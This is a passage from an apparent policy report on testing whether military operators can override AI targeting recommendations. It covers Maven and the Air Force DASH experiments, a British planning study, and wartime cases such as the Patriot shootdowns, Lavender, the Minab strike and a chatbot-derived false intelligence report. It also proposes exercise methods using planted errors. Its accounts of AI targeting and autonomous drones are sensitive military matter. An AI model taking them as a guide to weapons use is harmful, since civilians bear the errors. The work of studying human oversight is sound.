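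*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most detailed public account. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, and attended a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many consider the most efficient in US military history.

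Probasco doesn't explain how the corps measured performance, so it is unclear whether the comparison includes how well each group rejected bad targets. The smaller cell could be just as careful if the software took over clerical work, such as collecting images and passing requests along. But a process that involves many people gives each of them a chance to notice a mistake, and some of those checks may have disappeared with the extra staff.

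Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to agree on each decision, every pair would have 36 seconds. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, much less than the 21 seconds the patrol-ship operator needs.

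The goal at least counts a dismissal as a decision, so a unit that rejects bad targets isn't automatically falling behind. But Probasco gives no figures for dismissals. She notes that General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps early in the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting had become. That standard let developers change their plans, but it could also have discouraged refusals if efficiency was measured only by completed strikes.

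In at least one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing less well when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. This is evidence that users can detect a decline in performance, although Probasco doesn't say how the soldiers detected it or whether they had accepted any wrong targets first. The soldiers could also call on developers, and the corps worked in 90-day cycles of development and testing, but an operator who notices the same problem during a battle has to decide immediately which recommendations to refuse.

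More recent Scarlet Dragon exercises have also concentrated on equipment and speed. In December 2025, a rocket-launcher crew received target data through Maven, and its platoon leader told the Department of War that this let them "deploy and shoot faster". *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes a test, during an August 2026 exercise, of how well sensors could detect, track and identify small drones. Such a test can show how early a warning reaches an operator, but not whether she could act on it in time.

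### The US Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has done more to compare people's performance with and without AI. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week events in Las Vegas, where software developers build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. At the first event, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools to establish a baseline, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reports that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decision quality.

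More detailed results are available for three later events. In DASH 2, in July 2025, the software matched weapons to targets. In DASH 3, that September, it produced complete plans of action for operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH combined several tools into one process and added Space Force personnel to the teams. The DASH 2 figures below come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The others come from two official accounts by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

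| Event | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable | Under 1 minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans workable |
| MASH | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

The software times for DASH 2 and DASH 3 cover only the production of options, which a person still has to read and choose between. The MASH figure comes from an officer who used the tools. It includes people's work and works out to about 8 to 12 minutes per task. The tasks were different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the software in DASH 2 produced options about 120 times faster than people did, while the officer's team in MASH became only five or six times faster overall. The team may have spent some of the remaining minutes checking the software's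 output, which people need time to do before they can decide whether to override it.

DASH 2 produced recommendations that someone needed to reject. Claude said that not all of the machine's plans were viable and gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

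An operator could not check 300 options one by one, so she depends on the software's ranking or on a quick search. The important figure for human control is how often operators chose an invalid option, but the published accounts omit it. They also omit whether battle managers caught the bad plans themselves or evaluators found them afterwards. The Air Force may be able to find out, because human performance specialists collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork.

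The DASH 3 result is impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Air Force training also doesn't usually cover the scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), so the human teams might have done better on a familiar problem. With a tool that is right 97% of the time, an operator who reviews 30 plans should expect about one that won't work. The low error rate is good for the mission, but it gives observers little chance to see how the operator handles a mistake.

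Operators in DASH 3 probably changed some of the machine's plans. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of them "80% solutions" and said they gave her a starting point. Any changes she made were overrides if they corrected part of a recommendation that was wrong, but not if they only added details the software was never meant to supply. A log of each change and the reason for it would separate the two, but the published results don't report how many changes of each kind were made.

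The organisers also had a ready way to test overrides. Their simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand, a method known as "white carding". They could close an airfield just after the software produced a plan that used it, then see whether the operator noticed that the plan no longer worked. This would be particularly useful because weather caused the error that Claude described in DASH 2.

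In MASH, the participants' job included looking for faults in the AI's decision logic and reporting them to developers, who sat directly behind them, so the event should have produced many refusals. Henley reports that the number and quality of plans improved in the second week, but by then the participants had more practice and the developers had changed the software, so it's hard to tell which helped. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

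MASH also linked three tools from different teams. One identified possible actions against a target, another chose suitable weapons or other capabilities, and a third built the plans. If the first tool misidentifies a target, the third may produce a detailed and convincing plan for attacking the wrong thing. An observer would therefore need to record which stages the operator could see and whether the operator could correct an early mistake without starting again.

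Ohlund explained that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out an attack in space or cyberspace, and instead prepares options for a general to choose from. The battle manager may know why an option is doubtful, but the general, who has the authority to refuse it, sees only the final list. Exercise staff could test whether the battle manager's warnings reach the general by planting an error that the battle manager can detect.

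The Air Force held another DASH event in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and quickly produced plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and researchers again collected workload data. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental capacity, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. This would help human control if operators used the spare capacity to check recommendations, but they might take on more tasks instead.

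One definite override occurred in an earlier test in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits. The War Zone reports that a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help with the flight because he was convinced it would endanger him. His override worked, but we don't know whether he was right about the danger, so we can't say whether he correctly rejected the assistant or showed algorithm aversion.

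### The British planning evaluation

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studied slower decisions in its Machine Speed Command and Control project (2021–2024). *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, Leggatt and colleagues) describes two laboratory evaluations from early 2024. In these, two former military planners used AI tools to help plan Operation HUSKY, the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. One tool identified groups with an interest in an issue and described what each wanted. The other proposed "decisive conditions", changes in the situation that would give a commander a marked advantage.

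The researchers watched the planners at work and questioned them afterwards. They concluded that the planners and tools together produced richer analysis than either could have alone. The first tool drew attention to groups the planners hadn't considered, and the second prompted them to question their own ideas. The study had no comparison group of planners working without the tools, so these are judgements based on observation.

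The planners also thought that some of the second tool's proposals followed too mechanically from the operation's stated goal and that some dealt with small tactical matters. This happened because the tool had too little data about the weaknesses central to the problem and had to rely on the goal instead. The planners spent extra time working out where the proposals had come from and choosing the useful ones. They had reason to reject advice and apparently did, but the paper doesn't report how many proposals they accepted, changed or dropped.

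Errors would be difficult to count in this kind of planning. Turner and colleagues argue that accuracy means little here because no one can say in advance which plan is correct. Exercise staff can still plant factual errors, such as a port that the enemy has already destroyed, and see whether the planners catch them. Where proposals can't be checked this way, staff can observe whether planners have their own reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

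On that measure, the first tool's slowness helped during the evaluation, though nobody seems to have intended it as a safeguard. The tool took 10 to 15 minutes to produce its output, and the planners continued their own discussion while they waited, so they had time to form a view before they saw the output. A faster version could remove this benefit unless the planners recorded their own judgement first.

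The planners had fewer doubts about the first tool. Turner and colleagues suggest this may be because it did an analyst's job, whereas the second imitated work that planners do themselves. People may criticise a machine more readily when they know how to do its task. If so, exercise designers should plant errors in both kinds of output, because planners might be more likely to miss errors in the unfamiliar kind.

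The evaluation also varied how the first tool started work. Sometimes the planners chose an issue for it to analyse, and sometimes a second software agent suggested one, which the planners could accept, refine or reject. This was the closest these trials came to varying autonomy, although the planners still had to agree to the analysis. Turner and colleagues don't compare how often planners refused under the two arrangements. Members of the research team also stood in for parts of the second agent because it wasn't finished.

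The two planners worked in easier conditions than they would in a real headquarters. Both belonged to the research team, knew the scenario extremely well and had helped to create some of the tools' data. They faced no time pressure, and the researchers sometimes paused the work to clarify what the tools were doing. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend later trials with a new scenario, unfamiliar participants, time pressure and sparse data. The evaluation was a reasonable way to improve an early design, but it can't show whether a busy planner would spot the same weaknesses.

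### What Pentagon guidance asks testers to examine

The Pentagon's own guidance goes further than speed. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, divides testing into four areas. Each can reveal a different reason for a failed override:

| Type of test | What it examines | What it can show about an override |
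|---|---|---|
| AI model | How the model performs | How often the machine gives advice that someone should refuse |
| Systems integration | Whether the model works reliably within a larger system | Whether a stop command gets through |
| Human-systems integration | Whether people can understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions | Whether the operator can recognise a wrong recommendation |
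| Operational | How the system performs on representative missions against realistic adversaries | Whether the override still works under pressure |

The last column shows how the guidance could apply to override, which the definitions don't mention. A tester could satisfy the description of human-systems integration by showing that people make good decisions faster, without ever giving them a reason to refuse. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that tests should cover "calibrated trust", which means trusting a system as much as its reliability justifies. Tests of calibrated trust need to include incorrect recommendations, because an operator who trusts everything would otherwise look perfectly calibrated.

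These tests also go out of date. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that users should take part in testing throughout a system's life, and that traditional human-factors methods need adapting because AI systems require monitoring after deployment. In a system like Maven, with its 90-day development cycle, an override that worked in one exercise may not work in the next if an update has changed the display or the kinds of mistakes the software makes.

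### How to observe an override

Observation starts with a written plan for each planted event. The plan should state what is wrong with the recommendation, what evidence would reveal the problem and when it becomes available, what the participant should do, and when it will be too late to act. Without this plan, staff may argue afterwards about whether anyone should have intervened.

Suppose the patrol ship is in veto mode, with 30 seconds between each recommendation and the launch. The staff make the software pick track 7, which is a friendly helicopter. The record might look like this:

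| Seconds after the recommendation | Recorded by | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | System log | The software picks track 7 |
| 4 | Observer | The operator looks at the marker |
| 13 | Observer | She says, "That's one of ours" |
| 19 | Observer | She picks up the phone to call the captain |
| 30 | System log | The interceptor launches |
| 31 | Observer | The captain tells her to stop the launch |
| 33 | System log | She presses stop |
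| 36 | System log | The system carries out the command |

The operator appears slow from the system log alone, since she took 33 seconds to press stop. The observer's notes show that she had recognised the helicopter after 13 seconds and spent 12 seconds on the phone. In an interview afterwards, she said she thought she needed the captain's permission, although her orders allowed her to act alone. Without the call, her command would have taken effect at second 24, six seconds before launch.

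Time-stamped logs should cover what the software recommended, what appeared on the operator's screen, which mode was active, which commands the operator gave and how the system responded. All the clocks have to be synchronized, because if the console's clock is four seconds ahead of the launcher's, a real margin of six seconds could look like two. Staff should also check the log against a test command before the exercise, because some systems record that an order was received but not whether it was carried out.

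Trained observers can record what isn't in the log, such as where people look, what they say and whom they ask for help. They can practise by watching the same recording separately and comparing their notes. The observer beside the operator shouldn't know which recommendations are wrong, because even leaning forward when one appears could give the operator a clue. Another member of staff can follow the plan from a different room.

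In a replay interview, staff show the operator a recording of the event and ask what she was looking at, what she thought would happen next and what she believed she could do about it. They should pause the recording before the outcome and not tell her whether she was right. She may still fill gaps in her memory with plausible explanations, so staff should compare her account with the log.

Staff learn more if they repeat an event at several levels of difficulty. The scenarios from NATO's HFM-322 activity use critical decision points with graded variations. For track 7, the decision point is the moment when the operator can first stop the launch. The staff could vary it like this:

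1. The helicopter's identity appears on her screen immediately.
2. Its identity appears 10 seconds late.
3. Its identity appears 10 seconds late, and another alert needs her attention.
4. All of this happens while the phone line to the captain is down.

If she succeeds in the first two versions and fails in the third, workload is a likely reason. The staff can then run the same versions before and after an autonomy shift to see whether the override starts to fail sooner. They should change details that don't matter, such as the track number and direction of approach, or she may remember the answer. Different crews should also use the modes in different orders, so that practice doesn't make the later mode look safer than it is.

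### How an exercise can hide a blocked override

Many exercises have a planned ending. A live-fire event needs a closed range, an approved target and a unit ready to shoot, and visitors may have come to watch. Staff have already made sure the target is safe to hit, so an operator has little reason to refuse the strike. If she does, an instructor may tell her to carry on because the schedule depends on it. The log then records a successful strike with human approval, even though her refusal had no effect. Staff can avoid this by preparing a second ending in which the unit doesn't fire, and by recording every instruction an instructor gives.

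Range safety staff can also mask a failure, because if a safety officer stops the launch, the operator's own override remains untested. Safety staff still have to be able to stop real weapons, and planting a dangerous error in an exercise without them would be reckless. The record should name the person who intervened, and exercise staff should simulate the launch when they want to find out what the operator would have done alone.

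The presence of vendors can also make an override look easier than it is. More than a dozen defence contractors took part in African Lion, and the MASH developers sat behind the people using their tools. A developer can explain a confusing display, restart a frozen program or point out that the software is in a different mode. This help is useful during development, which was partly the purpose of the Air Force experiments. To test override, the staff should run some sessions with the software unchanged and the developers out of the room. They should treat any request for technical help that would be unavailable on operations as a finding.

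An exercise can't show much about whether operators would refuse wrong recommendations if the AI makes none. DASH 3's organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI. That is a good result for the software, but it doesn't show whether operators would have caught one. Waiting for natural errors is also unreliable, because staff may not recognise them until much later, if at all. Planted errors solve this problem as long as they look like mistakes the system could make. They also need to vary, because participants will soon learn to look for hospitals if every planted error is a hospital marked as a tank.

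An umpire who pauses the simulation can make a late override look successful. Suppose that, without a pause, the operator's stop command would take effect six seconds after launch. The umpire freezes the simulation for 20 seconds to explain a symbol on her screen, and she keeps thinking about the target while he talks. When the simulation restarts, she stops the launch with 14 seconds to spare on the simulation's clock, a margin she wouldn't have had at sea. Staff should therefore keep a second clock running through every pause and repeat the event without interruption, using a different target, before they count the override as a success.

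## What wartime cases show about human intervention

Exercise staff can only plant the errors they think of, so they need to compare those errors with mistakes people have made in war. The main question for each wartime case is which step of the override chain failed or worked.

### Air defence mistakes in 1988 and 2003

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that crew members told the captain the aircraft was descending, and that one of them reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian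 code.

The ship's Aegis combat system had not recommended an attack, so there was no machine decision to override. The crew had correct measurements but passed on wrong ones. Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit the situation they expect. Someone in the control room suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the remark. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew misunderstood the situation, and the captain might have decided differently if he had relied on the ship's computer.

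In 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries made the opposite kind of mistake. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the jet didn't answer an electronic request to identify itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air. British investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course if the crew had waited.

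On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a setting was misunderstood. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The order was in effect an autonomy shift that the commander had not intended.

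In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That advice was sensible for Patriot, but a general rule of overriding more often would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who needed to give more weight to the data on their screens. An exercise should therefore include events in which the machine is right and a colleague confidently reports something else.

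People can also make this kind of mistake without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement. His platoon fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he still wants people to decide whether to kill. His account shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, especially if one report has influenced the others.

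### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about rushed human review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's finding that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" even though the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

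If that error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. Even if officers had perfectly checked that each target was male, they would still have approved nearly all of the wrong targets, because the check couldn't distinguish a militant from a male civilian.

The officer's account fits Amoroso and colleagues' view that the shortage of time in Gaza was induced. He said he reviewed dozens of targets a day. If that meant 60, the reviews took 20 minutes in total, at 20 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each target would have taken five hours, though he may have had other duties.

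The Israeli army disputes much of this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts of target review could both be accurate, since the officers described what they did and the army described what its rules require, but they contradict each other about what Lavender is. The army has not published records that would show how long reviews took, and the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how common the 20-second review was.

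If the officers' account is right, they had the power to refuse and the information they needed may have been available elsewhere, but the procedure gave them little reason to look for it. An exercise could reproduce this situation by including a wrong target who passes the quick check and recording whether anyone opens the underlying intelligence.

### Ukraine

Avengers, an AI platform that analyses drone and camera footage for Ukrainian forces, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People still confirm the targets and decide which weapons to use. The article raises the question of when their confirmation becomes "a fiction" because exhausted staff can no longer examine what they approve.

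The time available to check each asset depends on the number of reviewers. A single reviewer working around the clock would have 50 seconds per asset. Ten reviewers on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes, which might be plenty for identifying a tank. The article doesn't give the number of reviewers or say how many identifications lead to an attack. It does report that front-line units operate at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. A unit with such losses may have to use inexperienced replacements, whereas an exercise usually tests rested, trained operators.

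Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, by contrast, is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act under rules set in advance. This argument is strong when only enemy drones are in the sky, but if friendly aircraft share the airspace, the conditions start to resemble those around the Patriot batteries in 2003.

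Radio links are another weak point, and jamming gives both sides an incentive to build drones that can finish an attack without an operator. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were completely beyond their operators' control. Their software had been trained to look for fuel canisters, which the Russians had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

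Without a working link, the only control left was the limits set beforehand, and those were poor because civilians also use fuel canisters. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. A working link would have let the operators intervene, but there's no evidence that they would have wanted to call off the attack.

Such attacks don't mean that most weapons in Ukraine choose their own targets. In 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that the country's military AI was experimental and overwhelmingly played supporting roles. Ukraine has since expanded its use of AI. Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian AI official, told the Associated Press that the country needs to decide faster than its enemy, but full integration of AI may still be several years away (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as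 the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*).

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a US missile struck a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces hit about 1,000 targets that day.

The US military has confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data during the war, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. Two sources told CBS News that Claude was one of these tools, though the Pentagon had not explained how it was used (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* says that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets.

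None of this establishes that software selected the school. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Military Times also reported that members of Congress were still waiting to learn whether a person had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an account of Los Angeles Times reporting, says the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

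Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people were at fault for the strike. A US senator, quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, said there was no reason to believe AI had any part in targeting but wanted to know "for a fact". Mehr is an Iranian agency, so its choice of quotations deserves some caution. Both people and software may have contributed to the strike, if people failed to update a database that software then used to recommend a target.

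The accounts matter for exercise design because each implies a different failure:

| What may have happened | Why nobody stopped the strike |
|---|---|
| The data was out of date, and nobody involved had seen anything newer | The approver had no cue to notice |
| A note identified the school, but staff missed it | The cue existed but nobody detected it |
| Someone had doubts but could not check them in time | There was too little slack |
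| Staff chose the target without AI | There was no machine recommendation to override, though someone could still have refused the strike |

No public account supports the third possibility, although the pace of the campaign makes it easy to imagine. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners may have prepared the list weeks earlier and many people may have shared the work, so we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the military had neglected targeting as a career for two decades, so some people who might have caught the error may never have been hired.

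According to Keating, Bloomberg reported in September that Palantir had changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change suggests the company saw a weakness worth fixing, but it does not prove that Maven recommended the school as a target.

AI had also not reached every part of the force. War on the Rocks' *The Last Mile of Pentagon Reform Runs Through the Brigade* describes how junior soldiers in a brigade sent to the war had to copy coordinates from drone video into notebooks and read them out to one command post after another. This was slow and could introduce errors, but each handover also gave someone a chance to object.

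### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, people stopped an operation based on false AI-derived intelligence. On 18 September, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The many accounts in other outlets don't independently confirm the story, because they all rely on CNN and its four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has commented publicly.

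The error began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. It's unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

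Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials decided to look more closely only shortly before the planned boarding, when military aircraft were already in the air. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that it is also unclear exactly how the error came to light, so we don't know whether a routine check, a suspicious officer or luck prompted the second look.

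The standard format probably made the mistake harder to notice. A commander who receives a chatbot's answer knows to be careful, but this answer looked like the reports that commanders were used to trusting, and its conclusion appeared to be a person's rather than a machine's. An exercise that tests only the person using the chatbot would miss this problem. Staff should also plant an error early and follow it to the commander, recording at each stage whether people can still tell where the claim came from.

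In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents will make this problem much worse. In her example, an agent receives two speed readings, 45 and 38 miles per hour, and decides that both come from the same vehicle. If it is wrong, the operator sees one vehicle instead of two and has no conflicting readings to investigate. She concludes that people can't exercise effective judgement over this part of the work, because the agent has already decided what the data means and what to look for next. The ship case supports her worry about interpretation, but officials there were able to examine how the analyst had produced the finished report. They could do so partly because a boarding takes hours to prepare, whereas a missile strike might not have left them enough time.

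CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no shared rules for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One source quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

### The approval button and time to think

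The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard testimony on military AI two days before CNN published its report. The commission is a body of the US House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass legislation. At that hearing, Military Times reported, Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university. Nobody from the Pentagon or an AI company testified, so the hearing could not establish how people review targets in practice.

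The cases support Mysyshyn's point. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, and Lavender's reviewers could reportedly refuse a target, but the power to refuse did not prevent the mistakes in either case. The ship case shows that a human check can work if someone has the time and inclination to question the evidence.

Supporters of military AI reply that faster analysis can give commanders more of that time. Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, said in October that the speed of AI should create more room for human judgement rather than replace it, according to the Young Journalists Club (2026), an Iranian state news outlet. Faster analysis can do this only if commanders don't use the time saved to attack more targets. Suppose a staff has an hour for each target and spends 50 minutes on analysis, leaving the commander 10 minutes to think. Software then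 cuts the analysis to 5 minutes. If the staff still handles one target an hour, the commander has 55 minutes. If it handles six, she has 5 minutes for each, half as long as before.

Moore also gave an example in which extra time might not help. An officer suspects that a house is a military site because a black pickup truck is parked nearby, and asks an AI system for evidence that supports the idea. Within seconds, the system finds 15,000 items that seem to confirm it, but the house may still be the wrong target. The items are real, but the system looked only for supporting evidence, as the officer asked, and many of the items may come from the same original source. A commander could read them all afternoon without finding the error, unless she also asked for evidence against the idea.

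### Interventions that leave no record

Wartime cases are a poor guide to how often interventions fail, because journalists and inquiries look at cases where something went badly wrong, or nearly did. Suppose one unit receives 1,000 wrong recommendations and rejects 990, while another receives 20 and rejects 10. Each unit accepts the other ten, so the public may hear about the same number of bad strikes from each, even though the first unit caught 99% of the errors and the second caught only half.

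The Patriot review is unusual because it gave a rough idea of how many opportunities for error there were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 aircraft sorties and 60 Patriot units, and reasoned that batteries had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error could therefore cause several shootdowns. The board also judged that Patriot had successfully engaged at least eight of nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which is relevant to any decision about turning off its automatic mode.

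Most records of current wars are secret. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part AI had played in the Iran campaign. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three senior senators later asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both Minab and the ship, but the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection.

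Successful interventions are even harder to find. Stanislav Petrov became famous for deciding in 1983 that a Soviet warning of US missiles was false, because reporting it as real might have led to nuclear war. When an officer removes a farmhouse from a target list during routine work, there is no wreckage and no inquiry, and perhaps nobody ever learns that the software was wrong.

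## Combining ratings and observations in one exercise

Exercise staff decide how many errors to plant, so they can calculate what share of wrong targets a crew catches, which nobody can do from wartime records. But they have no agreed measure to use. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the summary of a symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, lists "robust evaluation metrics" for human control among what researchers still need to develop.

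### An invented exercise

This example uses made-up numbers. A patrol ship's crew spends four days in a simulator, using software that assigns interceptors to incoming objects. Three operators take turns at the console under one captain. The software makes 80 recommendations in approval mode, then the captain switches it to veto mode and it makes 80 more. In each mode, the exercise staff deliberately cause 20 of the recommendations to be wrong, for example by having the software assign an interceptor to a friendly helicopter. The other 60 are right.

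The operator on duty rates the statement "I could have stopped it" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) after every planted error and after an equal number of correct recommendations. Questions about a single step would be more informative, but many questionnaires use general statements like this one. Nobody tells the operators what the interceptors hit until the exercise ends.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
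|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| Operator noticed the problem | 18 | 14 |
| Operator attempted an override | 17 | 12 |
| Override took effect | 17 (85%) | 7 (35%) |
| Correct recommendations | 60 | 60 |
| Needless overrides attempted | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Median rating after planted errors | 6 | 6 |

In approval mode, the operators approved two wrong launches, compared with 13 that went ahead in veto mode. In the third failure in approval mode, the operator saw the problem but was still hesitating when the request expired. That launch never happened, but the staff don't count it as an override because nobody refused the request.

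Because some recommendations were correct, the staff could count needless overrides. Gaube and colleagues write that good oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces, and on this ship a needless override could let an attacking drone through. In veto mode, the operators intervened less often against both correct and wrong recommendations, so some of the drop in attempts may come from reluctance to act rather than worse judgement.

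### Why the ratings stayed high

If the staff had used only the questionnaire, they would have concluded that the shift to veto mode made no difference. This is a realistic mistake because military testers often use surveys alone to evaluate how people work with a system, as Thomas, Wojton and colleagues (2017) observed in *A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing*. Guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), *Survey Design and Administration*, recommends using surveys to supplement objective data on people and systems, or when objective measurement isn't feasible.

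The median is part of the problem, because it can stay the same when individual ratings change. The operators gave a rating of 5 or more after 17 of the planted errors in approval mode and 15 in veto mode. That drop of two is still much smaller than the drop of ten in effective overrides.

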